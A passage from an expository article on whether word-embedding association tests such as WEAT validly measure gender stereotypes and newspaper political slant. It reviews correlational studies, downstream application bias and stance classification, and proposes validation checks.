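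A difference in how often the newspaper names the parties can create an association in the vectors even if its wording treats them alike. The newspaper may really use more favourable words around party X, but because party Y had a bad year rather than because its journalists prefer X. And journalists can favour a party for decades without changing how their readers vote.

### Occupations and first names

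The best-known evidence that the scores track something real is the correlation of 0.90 between the gender scores of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores of 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jesse, and the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 American census. For the occupations, the scores from GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88, although the two sets of vectors came from different text.

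Chance can't plausibly produce matches this close, so the vectors hold information about who does which job. That isn't evidence of prejudice, because if most nurses are women, accurate reports about nurses will contain "she" more often than "he".

A high correlation doesn't show that the text is accurate. Suppose women make up 20, 50 and 80 percent of three occupations, and a newspaper refers to their members as "she" 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time. The newspaper exaggerates both imbalances, but the correlation is still 1, because a correlation ignores the scale of the two measures.

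Associations between words for occupations can be compared with census figures, but there is no such benchmark for political parties. To decide whether a newspaper places party Y too close to "scandal", a researcher would need to know how close an accurate newspaper would place it, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared WEAT results with employers' decisions. In an earlier field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the names. Résumés with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. When WEAT was run on the same names, minus some rare ones, the European American names were closer to pleasant words in the GloVe vectors, with an effect size of 1.50. The two results agree in direction, but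 a single comparison can't show that names with higher scores get more interviews, and differences in name frequency could explain part of the WEAT result.

### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) made many more comparisons of this kind in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. For the present, they used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. For the past, they used nine sets of vectors, one per decade, trained on historical American texts and Google Books.

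Their score is a relative of WEAT's. They average the vectors of the words for each group and compare how far an occupation or adjective lies from the two averages in ordinary straight-line distance. (For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so distance and cosine rank pairs of words the same way.) The table shows how much of the variation in one measure a straight line accounts for in the other:

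| Outside measure | r² |
|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | 0.499 |
| Women's share of professional occupations only, 2015 | 0.595 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.123 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | 0.279 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | 0.065 |
| People's ratings of 230 adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 |

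All of these are statistically significant, but they vary widely. The first corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, well below the 0.90 of the 2017 study, and the weakest decade corresponds to one of 0.35. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a study of slant, because the text available to such a study is more like a decade of historical text than like Google News.

The relation between the scores and the census was similar from decade to decade. A single line fitted to all the decades had an r² of 0.236, and letting the line shift up or down for each decade raised this only to 0.298. This supports comparing scores over time. But in every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the male words, so scores can track the census even when zero does not correspond to equal numbers. Writers may have treated men as the default, or the greater frequency of male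 terms may have shifted the scores.

Garg and colleagues also show that the average occupation moved towards the female words between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of those occupations rose. Many other quantities also rose over those decades, so two matching trends are weaker evidence than a match across many occupations in one year.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether the scores reflect more than the actual makeup of the workforce by adding crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings alone accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the embedding scores, and the census figures alone accounted for 41 percent. With both in one regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the census figures no longer did (p > 0.2). They concluded that the embedding is closer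 to human stereotypes than to the actual workforce.

The ratings' stronger performance in the regression is the best evidence here that the vectors reflect more than the facts, but it has another possible explanation. Crowd workers know roughly who does which job, and they rated the same words that appear in the text, whereas the census describes official job categories. If the ratings are simply a more precise measure of who does the work, they would outperform the census data even if the text exaggerated nothing.

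Gender may also be an unusually easy case. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by Kozlowski and colleagues in which crowd workers rated 54 words, such as "boxing" and "salad", for their associations with gender, race and class. The ratings correlated with scores from Google News vectors at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class. Politics has few words that mark a side as reliably as "he" and "she" mark gender, so its correlation could well be closer to the one for class. The 0.90 for occupations therefore doesn't prove that a score for political slant works.

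### Associations in 25 languages

Whether the score matches people's attitudes is a separate question from whether it matches census data. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used Implicit Association Test results from 657,335 people in 39 countries to measure how strongly they associated men with careers and women with family. Participants also said directly how strongly they linked each word with men or women, as an explicit measure.

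For the main language of each country, Lewis and Lupyan took vectors trained on Wikipedia and, where available, on film and television subtitles. Native speakers translated the test words for nearly all the languages, and the researchers computed an effect size much like WEAT's. These are its correlations with three measures of the countries, with asterisks for results significant at the 5 percent level:

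| Measure | Subtitles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit association of men with careers | 0.50* | 0.48* |
| Explicit association of men with careers | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| Women's share of science and technology graduates | −0.55* | −0.19 |

Speakers of languages with a stronger association between men and careers tend to have a stronger implicit association between the two. This result is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because the correlation for Wikipedia is based on 25 languages and has a 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.74. The median age of a country's population predicted the implicit association at least as well, with a correlation of 0.61.

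The text did not reliably predict the explicit measure, which more closely resembles an author's declared preference. Lewis and Lupyan suggest that their explicit questions may have been too coarse. WEAT and the IAT may agree partly because they share a design and most of their words.

A second, preregistered analysis compared British and American participants on 31 IATs. Where an association was stronger in American English than in British English, American participants also tended to show it more strongly. The correlation was 0.3, so the language difference accounted for about 9 percent of the variation.

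Lewis and Lupyan say that correlations can't show whether language shapes people's associations, reflects them, or shares a cause with them. They looked to grammar for evidence and found that languages with more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" had stronger gender associations for occupation words, with a correlation of 0.77 on Wikipedia, and that their speakers had stronger implicit associations. As they point out, a Spanish document encouraging men to become nurses still has to use a gendered word for "nurse". So a language's vocabulary can affect a text's score whatever its author believes.

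Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, extended the comparison to 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 from a web crawl, and found stronger stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. This casts doubt on reading a WEAT score as a direct measure of sexism, because women don't generally have the fewest opportunities in richer countries. Richer countries' languages also tend to have larger Wikipedias, and an association can vanish from vectors trained on too little text, so any such comparison has to allow for corpus size.

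### Bias in software trained on the vectors

Researchers often justify measuring bias in word vectors by saying that it affects the software that uses them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether software is more biased when its vectors have higher WEAT scores. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText vectors with more or less bias, either by removing selected sentences before training or by moving word vectors together or apart afterwards. For each version they computed WEAT effect sizes, trained an application on the vectors, and measured how much better the application worked for one group than for another.

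One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. A biased system makes more mistakes when "she" replaces "he". The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between WEAT scores and application bias that held in all conditions. For coreference, they found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT scores correlated with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system catches) positively when the researchers had changed the finished vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text. They advise developers to test applications directly, though they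 still consider WEAT a good descriptive measure for human texts.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought that the word lists might be to blame. The original study had measured associations of careers, maths and science with gender, then tested whether the software mishandled physicians and secretaries. They repeated the work with 45 sets of vectors for each comparison, and added a test of racial bias. They also ran WEAT with words taken from the application's own test data. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the application's bias:

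| Application | Lists from the 2017 study | Lists matched to the application |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the word lists raised the correlation between WEAT scores and the coreference system's behavior from almost zero to very strong. A WEAT score can therefore predict what software does, but only for the words and task in question. Even then, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference system's accuracy score (F1).

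The strong correlations also come from a favourable setup. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by altering the vectors or the text with expanded versions of the word lists they used to measure it. This shows that moving those words changes how the software behaves. But two newspapers differ in many other ways, and the correlation across naturally different corpora could be much lower.

Matching the lists made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. A system that processes the whole tweet can account for this, while WEAT uses only the words' vectors.

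Newer work on models that handle images and text reports closer links. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between associations inside models such as CLIP and the results when the models retrieve images for a text or texts for an image. CLIP retrieves an image by comparing its vector with the text's vector, with no further training, so the task uses nearly the same quantity that the association test measures. A coreference system, by contrast, learns its own rules on top of the vectors, so it can ignore or amplify an association.

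Ono and colleagues also cite studies linking association scores to bias in image classification, captioning and sentiment classification, but they call the overall evidence mixed. The results for Chinese encyclopedias are mixed too, since the topic with the largest effect size barely changed how classifiers rated headlines.

Evidence about people is more limited. Ono and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sim and colleagues, who found that gender-biased output from image generators can change viewers' implicit associations. This finding is a reason to take effects on readers seriously, but it doesn't show that a newspaper with a higher WEAT score changes its readers more. Showing that would require an experiment with the newspaper's articles.

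### Association without endorsement

The claim that authors favour a side runs into a more basic difficulty. WEAT measures the company that words keep, and a sentence can put a party next to "corruption" for many reasons. All of these invented sentences do so within five words:

| Sentence | Reason for the association | The writer's attitude to party X |
|---|---|---|
| Party X's corruption disgraces the country. | Accusation | Hostile |
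| Party Y says that party X tolerates corruption. | Quotation | Unknown |
| Nobody has found any corruption in party X. | Negation | Neutral or friendly |
| The claims of corruption against party X are lies. | Criticism of the accusation | Friendly |
| Party X has promised to end corruption. | Topic | Neutral or friendly |
| Party X chairs the corruption committee. | Topic | Neutral |

Only the first sentence is an attack by the writer. The fourth defends the party but still worsens its score, because "lies" is also an unpleasant word.

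The other words in each sentence also affect the vectors, so a newspaper that keeps defending party X may bring its name closer to "honest" or "innocent". That can offset the effect of the name appearing near "corruption", but it doesn't necessarily do so. Suppose that two newspapers each print 100 sentences linking party X with corruption. The first prints 80 accusations and 20 defences, and the second prints 20 accusations and 80 defences. Counting the word pairs gives the same result for both, but scoring each accusation as −1 and each defence as +1 gives averages of −0.6 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

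Durrheim and colleagues examined vectors trained on South African newspaper articles containing the word "foreigner". The 20 nearest neighbours of "foreigners" include words about violence and xenophobia, along with words about citizenship, legality and asylum. They take this as a sign that the press uses the word in a biased way. It may be, but South Africa has had repeated violent attacks on foreigners, and a newspaper that condemned every attack would have to print "foreigners" near "violence" and "xenophobia". People use the word "xenophobia" to criticise hostility to foreigners. The list of neighbours therefore doesn't show whether a newspaper presents foreigners as dangerous or reports that they are under threat.

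Simple counts have the same weakness. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an automated analysis of 1,255 school books from 34 countries, counts an occupation as male when a male term appears in the same sentence. The paper notes that this method would count "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor, although the sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

Text can also be slanted without any hostile words. Durrheim and colleagues quote a British Home Office policy that "unaccompanied asylum seeking children" should "receive the necessary services and support". The wording is caring, but they read it as also conveying distrust of asylum seekers. A test based on pleasant and unpleasant words would probably detect only the caring tone.

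### Methods that read the claim

Stance classification identifies whether a writer is for, against or neutral towards a named target. It differs from sentiment analysis, which measures tone. For example, "I am delighted that party X lost" has a positive tone but expresses a stance against party X.

Usually, people first label a sample of sentences by the stance taken towards each party. At least two people label each sentence so that the researcher can measure how often they agree. The researcher then trains a model on the labels and tests it on labelled sentences left out of the training. Human coding uses the labels without a model, which is often enough. A few hundred sentences per newspaper will reveal a large difference between two parties, and anyone can read the sentences and dispute the result.

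Classifiers make mistakes too, but the researcher can estimate their effect. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of hostile sentences and wrongly marks 10 percent of the others as hostile. If 20 percent of one newspaper's sentences about party X are hostile and 40 percent of another's are, the classifier will report 24 and 38 percent, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 14. Subtracting 10 points and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true figures. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for both newspapers, so the researcher has to check them separately, especially if one newspaper often uses irony.

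WEAT has no equivalent correction because it produces no sentence-level judgements that a person could mark right or wrong. But it needs no labels, covers every mention in the corpus, and can use text from periods whose political language few people now understand.

The score can also detect slant that a sentence-by-sentence reading would miss. If a newspaper reported every scandal in party Y and ignored those in party X, each report could be neutral, but the association between party Y and "scandal" would grow. The researcher would still need to compare the coverage with the scandals that occurred, because even-handed coverage would produce the same association if party Y had more scandals.

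Durrheim and colleagues cite a study in which an embedding model and human coders agreed 87 to 95 percent of the time on which topics appeared in news paragraphs. That is a good result for identifying topics, but a study of slant needs to compare the model's results with human coding of which side a text takes.

### Validating a measure of slant

The most direct check is to score many outlets and compare the scores with independent ratings of their politics. Rozado and al-Gharbi did this with 47 American outlets and found correlations above 0.7. With 47 outlets, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82. The same correlation with only 10 outlets would hardly validate the score, because the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.92.

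A high correlation between the score and human ratings of slant can come entirely from the difference between left-wing and right-wing outlets. If the left-wing outlets all score about −0.05 and the right-wing ones about 0.05, the score separates the two groups but may not rank the outlets within either. Researchers who want to call one conservative newspaper more slanted than another should therefore compute the correlation among conservative newspapers alone. The ratings also need to describe the text. People who know an outlet's name may rate its reputation instead, so it is better to have them read articles with the name removed.

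Ratings of outlets can't show whether the score responds to attitude or to topic, because left-wing and right-wing newspapers differ in both. To separate the two, a researcher can code the stance of a random sample of sentences about each party from every outlet, then check whether outlets with a larger WEAT gap also have a larger gap in coded stance. If the score measures attitude, it should track coded stance more closely than the parties' time in office, how often each is named or the amount of crime reporting.

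An experiment on the corpus would test the same thing more sharply. The researcher makes two copies of the newspaper text, then adds 500 sentences accusing party X of corruption to one and 500 similarly worded sentences defending it against that accusation to the other. The researcher then trains several models on each copy and compares their scores with those from the original text. If the score measures favour, it should fall in the first copy and rise in the second. If it falls by about the same amount in both, it is measuring how often the newspaper discusses party X and corruption together.
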